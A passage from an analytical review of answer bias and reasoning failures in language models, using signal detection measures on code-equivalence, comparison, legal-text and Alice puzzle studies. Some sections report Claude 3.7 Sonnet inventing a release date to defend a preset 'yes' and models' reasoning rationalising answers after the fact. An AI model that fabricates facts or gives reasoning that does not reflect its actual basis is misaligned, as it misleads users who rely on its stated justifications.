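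The criterion also doesn't identify the source of a lean. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions about when a model should act, defines c relative to the midpoint of the two distributions. A model that is quick to answer "equivalent" and a model to which all the pairs look alike can therefore have the same c. The prompt can also affect the lean. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same formulas for refusals of unsafe requests, and its title states the main result. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and their yes-or-no-style answers often depended on the order of the options. The researchers averaged over both orders before measuring the lean. The same distinction between ability and lean is central to a dispute over how models judge grammatical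 sentences.

### Program equivalence

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models whether the two programs in each of 2,400 pairs were equivalent, and told them to answer only yes or no. Half the pairs were equivalent. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall score, 78.0%. In two of the six categories, the models leaned strongly towards "not equivalent".

One of these uses CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. Its equivalent pairs are versions of the same calculation that a compiler has organised differently, and its non-equivalent pairs come from different calculations. The other category uses x86-64 assembly, the low-level instructions of ordinary processors, and compares programs with rewrites by an optimiser that searches for faster instruction sequences. Each category has 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent pairs. The last two columns below show the results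 of applying the formulas to the published rates, with half a response added to each count because z is infinite at 0% and 100%.

| Model and category | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, CUDA | 27.5% | 9.5% | 59.0% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1, CUDA | 28.0% | 6.0% | 61.0% | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CUDA | 62.5% | 38.0% | 62.3% | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini, x86-64 | 69.5% | 0.5% | 84.5% | 2.94 | 0.96 |
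| DeepSeek-R1, x86-64 | 57.5% | 1.0% | 78.2% | 2.43 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o, x86-64 | 68.5% | 38.0% | 65.2% | 0.78 | −0.09 |

The criterion for o3-mini is almost the same on x86-64 and CUDA, so it leans toward one answer about equally in both. But it discriminates very well on x86-64 assembly code and rather weakly on CUDA, where its sensitivity is about a quarter as high. A neutral criterion would raise its accuracy from 84.5% to about 93% on x86-64, but only by about five points, to 64%, on CUDA.

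Claude 3.5 Sonnet's CUDA results are almost identical to Model 2's. Claude had the highest accuracy of all 17 models in that category, but DeepSeek-R1 seems to have been better at telling the pairs apart and to have lost points by giving one answer too often. This ranking is tentative because their d′ values differ by only about one and a half standard errors.

GPT-4o judged almost every CUDA pair non-equivalent, whether or not it was. It called none of the 200 equivalent pairs equivalent, and 2 of the 200 non-equivalent ones. On x86-64 it favored neither answer much, so a general preference for the word "no" doesn't explain the CUDA result.

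Li and colleagues attribute the lean to the extensive restructuring in these categories, which makes equivalent programs look very different. If a model relies on resemblance, it will find little evidence of equivalence in either kind of pair, and a threshold that suits more similar programs will be too high. A small follow-up with o3-mini supports this. The model correctly judged two versions of a matrix calculation to be equivalent. Li and colleagues then deleted a synchronisation instruction from one version, which allowed some parts of the program to read data before others had written it. The model still answered "equivalent", and did so again when they deleted a different one. It answered correctly after a hint about the missing instructions, so it could apparently recognise the fault but had not checked for it.

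Prompting helped little. Four solved examples, two of each kind, raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5%, while a request for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 62.5%. A bias towards one answer also doesn't explain all the errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.5% on 400 pairs of C programs that differed by a deleted piece of code, where it had to judge whether the deleted code would ever have run. Such a bias alone can't push accuracy below 50% on a balanced test, so something in those pairs must have led the model to the wrong answer.

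### Programs in different languages

*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) had nine models compare programs in C++, Java and Python that people had written for programming contests. It treated two correct solutions to the same problem as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect solution as non-equivalent. The table gives the models' results on pairs in different languages, averaged over the language combinations, with d′ and c calculated from those averages.

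| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.7% | 9.5% | 2.25 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.0% | 10.2% | 1.60 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 97.7% | 0.48 | −2.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 56.7% | 40.3% | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.0% | 60.5% | 0.26 | −0.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.3% | 54.5% | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98.0% | 97.2% | 0.15 | −1.98 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 33.3% | 29.7% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
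| Mistral-7B | 100% | 98.8% | not defined | strongly negative |

The bias varies by model, and even the two CodeLlama models favor opposite answers. Only OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-OSS-20B discriminate well, and a neutral criterion would raise their accuracy only slightly, by less than half a point for o4-mini and about two and a half points for GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the other models discriminate very poorly, so there is little for their bias to obscure. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B has the most balanced answers of the nine models but is right only 58% of the time. The d′ of 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B is imprecise because small changes in rates near 100% change z a lot.

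Llama-3.1-8B makes the opposite error in EquiBench, where a version of it accepted only 2% of the equivalent CUDA pairs and 1% of the equivalent assembly pairs. Appearance alone doesn't explain the reversal, because a Python program and a C++ program look different too. The prompts may have contributed. Sun and colleagues told the models to reason about the programs' behaviour instead of relying on surface similarity, and EquiBench's prompts for CUDA and assembly code contain no such instruction. The contest prompts also include the problem that both programs try to solve, which may suggest that the programs do the same thing. Whatever the cause, the model doesn't favour the same answer on every test. It scored 84% on short Python programs with small artificial edits, so it doesn't answer "equivalent" to everything.

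Harder problems had a different effect on o4-mini. Its rate of "yes" answers on equivalent pairs fell from 83.0% for the easiest problems to 54.2% for the hardest, while its rate on non-equivalent pairs rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. The model became much worse at telling the pairs apart (d′ fell from about 2.6 to 0.5) but developed no strong bias toward either answer (c stayed between 0.1 and 0.4). Similarity between the programs had a smaller effect. After Sun and colleagues controlled for difficulty, language, length and the correct answer, o4-mini was still somewhat more likely to call programs equivalent when their code was similar.

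Part of o4-mini's slight lean towards "not equivalent" may come from mislabelled pairs. Sun and colleagues ran the model three times on 900 pairs, and its answer contradicted the label at least twice on 81 of them, 35 labelled equivalent and 46 labelled non-equivalent. When they examined these cases, they found that the model was right in 17. In 13 of the 17, the contest problem allowed several valid outputs, so two correct solutions could give different results. In the other 4, the model had found a real difference or fault that the contest's tests had missed. All 17 appear to have been wrongly labelled equivalent. Without them, the model would have made proportionally fewer repeated errors on equivalent pairs than on non-equivalent ones, which would reverse the lean in this sample.

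Most of the remaining errors were failures to follow the code. In 21 cases the model identified the general approach but missed a detail of execution, such as how a variable changes inside a loop. In another 11 it answered that the programs were equivalent after identifying a similar algorithm. Its answers also changed between runs on 162 of the 900 pairs.

Checking a program against a written requirement is a related kind of comparison. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models correct and faulty versions of the same functions. Asked a yes-or-no question, GPT-4o rejected 43 of 164 correct functions in one set and accepted 4 of the 164 faulty ones. When the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it rejected 120 correct functions and accepted no faulty ones. With "meets the requirement" as the signal, bias (c) rose from 0.65 to 1.68, while sensitivity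 (d′) fell only from about 2.6 to 2.1. The second d′ is imprecise because there were no false alarms, but GPT-4o clearly still distinguished correct functions from faulty ones well.

Asking for reasons therefore made GPT-4o much stricter without making it better at finding faults. The wording may have contributed, since the prompt asked for an explanation and a repair only after a "no". On the same set, though, asking for an explanation made Mistral Small more lenient, and it accepted 14.6% of the faulty functions instead of 6.7%.

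### Yes to both, or no to both

Another way to detect a lean is to ask opposite questions. If X and Y differ in size, the correct answer is "yes" to exactly one of "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so a model that gives the same answer to both is wrong on one of them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, built 4,834 such pairs from facts about places, people, books, films and songs. They asked models each question ten times in separate conversations and told them to reason step by step before answering.

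A pair counted as a failure only if three conditions held. The model had to be at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other. Its answers to questions of that type had to lean at least 5 points towards "yes" or "no" overall. The correct answer to the question it did worse on had to be the opposite of that lean. GPT-4o mini failed on 13.5% of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%. Stronger models failed far less often, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on two pairs when allowed a small amount of reasoning.

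In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered two questions about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared latitudes and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 trials. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200, often on the grounds that "south of" had no useful meaning for places on different continents.

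Even here, the model still distinguished the true statement from the false one. If the other answers were all "yes", it answered "yes" to the true statement 37% of the time and to the false one 1% of the time. For this pair, d′ is then about 2.0 and c is about 1.3. The model had the relevant facts and usually used them when the statement was false, but a strong lean towards "no" overrode them when it was true.

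By contrast, when asked whether the Indian film *Taal* came out later than another, *Puratchikkaaran*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answered "yes" in all 25 trials. It also answered "yes" in 23 of 25 trials when asked the reverse. It always gave the correct year for *Taal*, 1999, but changed the year for *Puratchikkaaran* to suit the answer. When Arcuschin and colleagues asked directly for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model gave several dates between 1987 and 2013 with extended thinking, and answered that it had no specific information without it. The model favored "yes" here instead of distinguishing the two questions because it lacked this release date, and it made one up instead of stating that it had none.

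Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern "implicit post-hoc rationalization", meaning that the model's reasoning defends an answer it was already inclined to give. A simpler explanation would be that the two wordings lead the model to recall different facts. To test this, they sorted the failures by what changed between the two answers. Among models with at least 30 failed pairs, the model changed its argument but not its facts in a median of 18% of failures, which different recall can't explain. In a median of 52%, only the facts changed. Those cases fit either explanation, although the direction of the changes favours rationalization.

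They also trained probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, recorded while it processed the prompt. A probe could predict about two-thirds of the variation in how often the model answered "yes" to different types of question, including types the probe wasn't trained on. This suggests that some of the bias toward one answer exists before the model writes any reasoning. But the two-thirds figure is the best result from many layers and positions, and a correlation doesn't show that this activity causes the answer.

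The very low failure rates should be treated with some caution. One researcher checked 300 of the pairs that had passed the filter for ambiguous wording and found that about 2% were still ambiguous. Most of the models had failure rates below 2%, so unclear questions could account for a large share of the best models' remaining failures. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself about the area of the Venezuelan city of Mérida, which published sources give as both 27 and 59 square kilometres. When Arcuschin and colleagues took 100 responses per question for eight of the better models, about a quarter of the failures disappeared.

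Letting models reason more or abstain did not reliably stop them from favoring one answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed only a little reasoning, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear yes or no on 27.1% of the questions. When it was allowed the most reasoning, this fell to 6.5%, but failures rose from 0.04% to 0.25% of pairs, apparently because the model now found reasons for a definite answer. Allowing "N/A" as an answer reduced failures from 7.4% to 4.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku but only from 13.5% to 12.8% for GPT-4o mini.

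A base model, Llama 3.1 70B, failed on 3.3% of the pairs, compared with 2.1% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, so training to please users can't be the only cause of the problem. Reversing the questions also changes which item comes first, and order alone can affect comparisons. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that biases towards answering "yes" or "no" were more prominent than the other biases they had expected.

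### Answers steered by "more" and "less"

A word in the question can also bias a model toward one answer. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 short problems comparing two people, for example on how much money they spend or how long they clean. Models had to work out both totals and say whether the second person's was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each problem had 14 prompts, some neutral and others containing "more", "less" or "equal" in a question or a background remark. The numbers were the same in all 14, so the correct answer was too.

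For each possible answer y, they calculated a directional error:

DirErr(y) = (number of times the model wrongly answered y) / (number of problems for which y was wrong)

DirErr is the false-alarm rate for an answer y. If a model answers "more" on 60 of the 213 problems for which "more" is wrong, its DirErr for "more" is 28%.

When given a neutral prompt and asked for a one-word answer, most of the six models favoured "more". Their directional error for that answer ranged from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for Qwen2.5-3B when the instruction came first. Adding the word "more" to the prompt usually raised this error, and adding "less" had a similar effect on wrong "less" answers. Wrong "equal" answers were rare under neutral prompts but reached 94% in one condition when the prompt contained "equal".

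Since the sums didn't change, a shift in the criterion is the natural explanation. But a false-alarm rate can't confirm this without the matching hit rate, because the extra words might also have made the models worse at the sums. Qwen2.5-3B's bias toward "more" must have left little room for discrimination. It answered "more" to 93% of the problems for which that was wrong, so even if it had answered "more" to every problem for which that was right, the two rates would have differed by only 7 points.

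A word in the prompt sometimes steered models towards the opposite answer. With a background remark containing "less" at the end, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly answered "more" 58% of the time, compared with 25% when the remark contained "more". This may be a reasonable response to the remark's meaning. A remark that the *first* person often spends less implies that the *second* often spends more, and the answer is about the second person. Some of the apparent effect of single words could therefore come from misleading background information.

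Letting the models write out their reasoning brought most directional errors below 30%. The models could evidently do many of these sums but had no room to work them out in the one-word format. When Shafiei and colleagues required a fixed format with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer, more of the steering remained. Models often calculated correctly and then worded the result to match the prompt. For example, a model might conclude that "Person A spends less money than Person B", which is true, when the expected answer was "more" because B's spending was the subject. Such an error shows a bias in how the model reports the comparison, while its ability to tell which amount is larger is intact.

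### A lean towards "no"

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever the statements say, a habit called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias on questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a clause. Three other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed, and a fourth began with "Don't you agree".

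Braun found no general tendency to agree, and concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. Replacing the neutral question with a plain yes/no question in English increased answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o, for example, chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 when asked the neutral question, and answered "no" 2,145 times when asked the yes/no question. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

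The first part of this conclusion is well supported, but the claim about the word "no" is weaker. A "no" to "Do you agree?" rejects the statement, while a "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts it. A consistent model would therefore say "no" to exactly one of the two questions for each item, or 3,394 times in all. A lean towards the word itself would push the total above that. The English counts were as follows:

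| Model | "No" to "agree" | "No" to "disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 |
| Mistral Small | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 |

Four of the five totals are well below 3,394, and GPT-4o's is only slightly above it. Braun reached a different conclusion because he compared every count of "no" with the number of second-option answers to the neutral question, but the count for "Do you disagree?" should be compared with the number of first-option answers. But all five models rejected the statement more often in all four English rewordings. They seem to have become more likely to reject a statement when the prompt presented it for approval, which is close to the opposite of acquiescence.

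Part of this change may come from the neutral version, which always listed the accepting option first. A preference for the first option would have raised acceptance there and made every other version look more negative.

It is also unclear from Braun's figures whether the models became worse at telling valid clauses from void ones as they rejected more clauses. Braun reports that correct rejections often increased more than incorrect ones, which would improve accuracy, but the percentages are hard to reconcile with the totals. For GPT-4o on the plain yes/no question, correct rejections rose by 48% and incorrect ones by 29%, yet all rejections together rose by 70%. Averaging over separate tasks might explain the mismatch.

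## The view that breakdowns show reasoning that does not generalise

Many of the errors described so far depend on details that should make no difference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly but 8.7 and 8.12 correctly. One explanation is that the models have no general procedure for such questions, so they do well on versions that resemble their training text and badly on others that the same procedure would solve.

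The best-known evidence for this view comes from a puzzle about a girl called Alice and her siblings. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave the puzzle to dozens of language models and reported a dramatic breakdown of basic reasoning. The puzzle describes one family and asks for a number, so it is not a comparison question. It became the standard example because it is short, most adults find it easy, and the leading models of 2024 often got it wrong confidently. It also comes with control questions, which most reports of simple errors lack.

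### The Alice in Wonderland puzzle

The puzzle states that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asks, "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" Each brother has Alice's M sisters plus Alice herself, so the answer is M + 1. Nezhurina and colleagues filled in the template in four ways:

| Version | Alice's siblings, in the order given | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
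| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

The number of brothers never affects the answer, and the same step solves all four versions. The models received each version with three kinds of prompt. The standard prompt called for a solution and a final answer in a fixed format. The "thinking" prompt added an instruction to think carefully and double-check the work, and the "restricted" prompt allowed only the answer.

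GPT-4 attempted each version 60 times with each prompt. Whichever prompt it received, it was almost never right on version 3 and almost always right on version 4. Chance can't explain such a gap, because the standard error of a success rate p over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 6.5 percentage points for 60 trials.

These swings are not visible in the averages over all four versions. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), the final version of the study by Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, reports that with prompts that allowed working, GPT-4 answered correctly 48% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%. No other ordinary model in that comparison passed 40%, and some, such as Cohere's Command R+ and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, never gave a correct answer.

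Researchers can often remove occasional slips by running a model many times and taking its most common answer, a method called majority voting. It fails on the hard versions because the most common answer is wrong. On version 3, even GPT-4o's most frequent answer was 4, the number of Alice's sisters, when the correct answer is 5. In one response to the same version, Claude 3 Opus reasoned that a brother has as many sisters as Alice has, which leaves out Alice herself. It answered 4 and added that it had double-checked and found no mistakes.

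Nezhurina and colleagues also tried changes that shouldn't matter. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" to the puzzle raised the models' average scores, although the word "she" already conveyed this. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B improved most clearly. Adding 60 to both numbers (giving Alice 63 brothers and 66 sisters, for example) lowered most models' averages. The large differences between versions of the puzzle remained in both experiments.

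### The control questions

A model might fail the puzzle because it can't add, doesn't understand family words or misreads numbers. To check for this, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of Alice's family and changed the question:

| Control question | Answer | Ability it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Following a family relation from one sibling to another |
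| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing addition and doing it correctly |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Recognising Alice as a girl and counting her with her sisters |

They chose the numbers so that the correct answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2. Most models scored close to 100% on all the controls, and the swings between versions mostly disappeared. Command R+ was among the successful models, although it never solved the original puzzle. This is good evidence that problems with arithmetic or with splitting numbers into tokens don't explain the failures. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise that the four versions have the same structure.

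At least one model, NuminaMath-7B, was an exception. This small model had won a contest by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level problems, but it scored near zero on the original puzzle. It did much better on the controls, though its success at counting the girls still varied strongly with the numbers in the question, so the controls don't fully rule out a simpler difficulty.

### Leaked questions and reasoning models

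Once a puzzle is public, a model may solve it because it has seen the puzzle or something close to it in training. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect this happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored close to 100% on the original puzzle but did badly on a variant. The variant introduces Alice and Bob as sister and brother, gives Alice's number of sisters and Bob's number of brothers, and asks how many brothers Alice has. As in the original, the answer is one more than a number in the question, here Bob's number of brothers.

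To show how such a pattern could arise, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still failed the variant with Bob. Training on a puzzle can therefore improve performance on one template without producing a more general skill. The experiment doesn't show that this happened to Claude. The puzzle became public in May 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, so the puzzle had only a few weeks to enter its training.

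The researchers tested reasoning models on versions of the puzzle that the models were less likely to have seen. One version replaces siblings with friends and states that all the people mentioned are friends with each other and have no other friends. The table compares scores on this version with scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
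|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The larger reasoning models did much better than ordinary models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which averaged below 20% across three of the newer puzzles. But most of the reasoning models did well on some versions of a puzzle and badly on others. Training method mattered less than one might expect. For example, s1.1-32B outscored DeepSeek-R1 on the friends puzzle, although its developers made it by training an existing model on about 1,000 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1.

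R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B's score of 0.3% is oddly low, because Nezhurina and colleagues estimate that guessing a small number would be right about 10% of the time. The model must either have made the same mistake almost every time or given answers that the scoring didn't recognise. A lack of general reasoning alone would not push a score so far below guessing.

The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied less, but o3-mini's still varied widely on a puzzle about colleagues. In this puzzle, Alice has three male and M female colleagues. One of the women, Matilda, also belongs to a second circle of colleagues around Bob, which contains one other woman. Matilda therefore has M + 1 female colleagues: Alice, the other M − 1 women in Alice's circle, and the other woman in Bob's. o3-mini was right over 90% of the time when M was 1, but less than 10% of the time when M was 6.

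These two versions differ by only one number, so they make a cleaner test than the original puzzle, but they may not be equally difficult. When M is 1, Matilda is Alice's only female colleague, and the solver doesn't have to separate her from a larger group. o1-preview also did better with M at 1 than at 3, 5 or 6. A small difference in difficulty could hardly make a solver with a sound method drop from 90% to 10%, but it might help researchers find where a model's method goes wrong.

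### Easy tasks from Google DeepMind

A second study, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), tests the same view on a wider range of problems. It mentions the 9.11 error and the Alice puzzle as examples of simple failures that researchers had found in isolation. To look for common causes, the group, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote programs that generate easy problems and can make them longer without requiring any new kind of step.

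The tasks were counting words or characters in a paragraph, evaluating or negating logical formulas, solving word problems about people who exchange things such as apples, and planning a trip within a budget. Each setting had 20 random problems. The scores are accuracy for the logic tasks and "pass@5" for the others. Pass@5 normally means that a problem counts as solved if any of five attempts is right. The table gives the results for four of the seven models.

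| Task and setting | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one word, short paragraph | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Count six words, longer paragraph | 95% | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Evaluate a formula 4 levels deep | 100% | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| Evaluate a formula 12 levels deep | 35% | 35% | 17% | 35% |
| Word problem with 1 irrelevant person | 50% | 75% | 58% | 50% |
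| Same, with 6 such people and 60 irrelevant sentences | 30% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Visit 5 of 10 cities | 100% | 90% | 34% | 70% |
| Visit 8 of 20 cities | 75% | 5% | 0% | 10% |

The formula task offered four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the models did little better than that on the deepest formulas. OpenAI's o1 did best at counting, but even its score fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in much longer paragraphs.

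Many of these results don't show whether a model's reasoning generalises. If a solver has probability e of making an error at each step, it completes n steps without an error with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. A solver that is right 99% of the time at each step would finish a 100-step problem correctly only 37% of the time, even if its method were general. Malek and colleagues cite this build-up of errors as one cause of the decline. Problems described as easy can also be long. A formula 12 levels deep can contain up to 4,096 basic terms, and few people would evaluate one without a mistake. Nezhurina and colleagues regard the constant length of their problems as an advantage for this reason.

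Changing the names in a formula is a better test because it doesn't change the number of logical steps. Malek and colleagues wrote the formulas with single letters, words about films or random strings of 20 characters. They attribute some errors to unfamiliar names. On negation at the greatest depth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80% with letters and 62% with random strings, and o1 scored 75% and 62%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82% with both. With 20 problems per setting, differences of this size are uncertain. Long random strings are also harder to copy, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean the model's logic failed.

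Their most useful evidence comes from changing a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. In the easy version there are 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon.

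Every model did worse on the easy versions than on the original puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94% to 63%, GPT-4o from 75% to 20% and OpenAI's o3 from 88% to 74%. Many answers contained steps that belonged to the original puzzle. In 22 of its 97 responses, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and so gave a wrong answer.

Malek and colleagues also wrote a third version of 64 of the puzzles, with the same easy logic in a new setting. For instance, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams.

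| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this comparison improved when the setting changed, so they could solve at least some of the easy problems whose familiar wording had misled them. A build-up of errors doesn't explain the failures, because the easy versions need fewer steps than the originals. A model might have treated the changed number as a typing error and answered the original puzzle. That would be a misreading, though an unhelpful one if the response didn't mention the change.

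### The argument from irrelevant variation

The case for this view can be set out in four steps:

1. A solver with a general procedure does about equally well on versions of a problem that differ only in irrelevant ways.
2. Language models do far better on some of these versions than on others.
3. The control questions exclude simpler causes, such as poor arithmetic or a failure to understand family words.
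4. The models therefore do not solve these problems with a general procedure.

The differences between the versions may not all be irrelevant. *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown* (2024), from Helmholtz, the German research association to which Jülich belongs, mentions that the order of brothers and sisters changes as well as the numbers. Versions 3 and 4, on which GPT-4 scored near 0% and near 100%, have the same numbers in the same places and differ only in the positions of the words "sisters" and "brothers".

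Order doesn't explain every swing. When the puzzle included "Alice is female", GPT-4o did well on versions 2 and 4 and badly on 1 and 3, though each pair has one version that begins with brothers and one that begins with sisters. Versions 2 and 4 have fewer sisters (two and one, compared with six and four), so small numbers may have helped. But neither the order nor the number of sisters should matter to a solver who adds one to M. The objection therefore helps explain the swings but doesn't support the idea that the models had a robust procedure.

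Another doubt is that the answer M + 1 rests on an unstated assumption that all the children share the same parents. If Alice's brother is a half-brother, he may have sisters who are not related to her. But that possibility exists equally in all four versions, so it can't explain why GPT-4 solved one and failed another, and it gives no particular reason to answer M. The friends puzzle states the assumption it needs, and accuracy still swings between versions. Its wording is awkward ("How many female friends does male friend of Alice have?"), but equally so in every version.

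The size of the swings may be more misleading than their existence. Nezhurina and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature (T) controls how random the choice of each token is. Software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose one token decides between the correct answer, 4, and a wrong answer, 5, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, it will print 4 about 98% of the time. If another version of the puzzle reverses the two probabilities, it will print 4 only about 2% of the time. A drop of 20 percentage points in the model's probability for the correct answer then makes the model look as if it has gone from almost always right to almost always wrong.

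Sixty trials at such a low temperature also provide much less information than sixty different problems would. Nezhurina and colleagues checked other settings and found the same main pattern, so temperature alone doesn't produce the differences. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a puzzle this simple has also hardly mastered it. But the low temperature does weaken the evidence that the model has entirely different abilities on two versions of the puzzle.

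Song and colleagues list several human biases that models share, including sensitivity to the order of information and to how a question is phrased. If such sensitivity proved that a solver had no general procedure, we would often have to conclude the same about people. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the puzzle as easy for adults and arguably for children, but they report no experiment testing how consistently people solve the four versions.

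There is some evidence of a real difference between people and models on other problems. Stevenson et al. (2024) asked children, adults and language models to solve analogies between strings of letters. For example, if "a b" becomes "a c", then "j k" should become "j l". They then posed the same kind of problem with Greek letters and with a list of symbols. Children and adults easily carried the method over to the new material, but the models did not. This supports the view that those models generalised less well than people, though they are now old and the task was different from comparison questions.

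The controls leave more possibilities open than Nezhurina and colleagues suggest, because a model with a false rule about siblings could pass the control question about Alice's sister and still fail the puzzle. The model could assume that any two siblings have the same number of brothers and the same number of sisters. This assumption gives the correct answer, N, for Alice's sister, because she and Alice do have the same brothers. For Alice's brother, it gives M, the most common wrong answer and the one that Claude 3 Opus defended.

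A model that correctly counts all the girls can include Alice when the question draws attention to girls, but it may still leave her out when the question is about a brother. The improvement after adding "Alice is female" suggests that this sometimes happens. Song and colleagues describe a broader class of failures in which models can do each part of a task but can't combine the parts, and the Alice results fit that description well. The controls are stronger evidence that models have the necessary skills than that they use and combine them.

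A related objection is that a solver may have a general procedure but use it unreliably. Random slips alone wouldn't produce the results, because they should affect all four versions about equally. But a model may start the right procedure only when certain cues are present. Claude 3 Opus once solved a version with three brothers and three sisters by first counting Alice's three sisters and then correcting the count to include Alice. The same reasoning would have solved version 3, where the model failed. Probing the model's internal activity might help show whether the model lacked this step in version 3 or had it but didn't use it.

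Nezhurina and colleagues accept much of this. The revised *Alice in Wonderland* includes the sentence "We do not conclude entire absence of reasoning from the observations." Nezhurina and colleagues found that the larger models' correct answers usually came with correct working, and they call this reasoning fragile. The paper's original subtitle included the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown", which is missing from the title of the 2026 version. The surviving claim is that the models of 2024 and early 2025 did not reliably use a suitable procedure whenever a problem called for one, which is weaker than the claim that they had none.

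Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "generalise". The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, complains that people mean different things by it. The traditional statistical sense is doing well on new examples of the same kind as the training examples. Nezhurina and colleagues require more: equal success on every version of a problem with the same structure. A model could meet the first standard and fail the second.

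It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond this family of puzzles, and Nezhurina and colleagues name the narrow range of their problems as a key limitation. They compare the results with GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test that varies the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. GPT-4o's scores varied by only about 7 points on GSM-Symbolic, compared with 67 on the Alice puzzle. Llama 3 8B averaged over 69% on GSM-Symbolic and under 15% on Alice. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar school problems in training. Alternatively, the Alice puzzle may be unusually misleading because the wrong answer, M, appears in the question.

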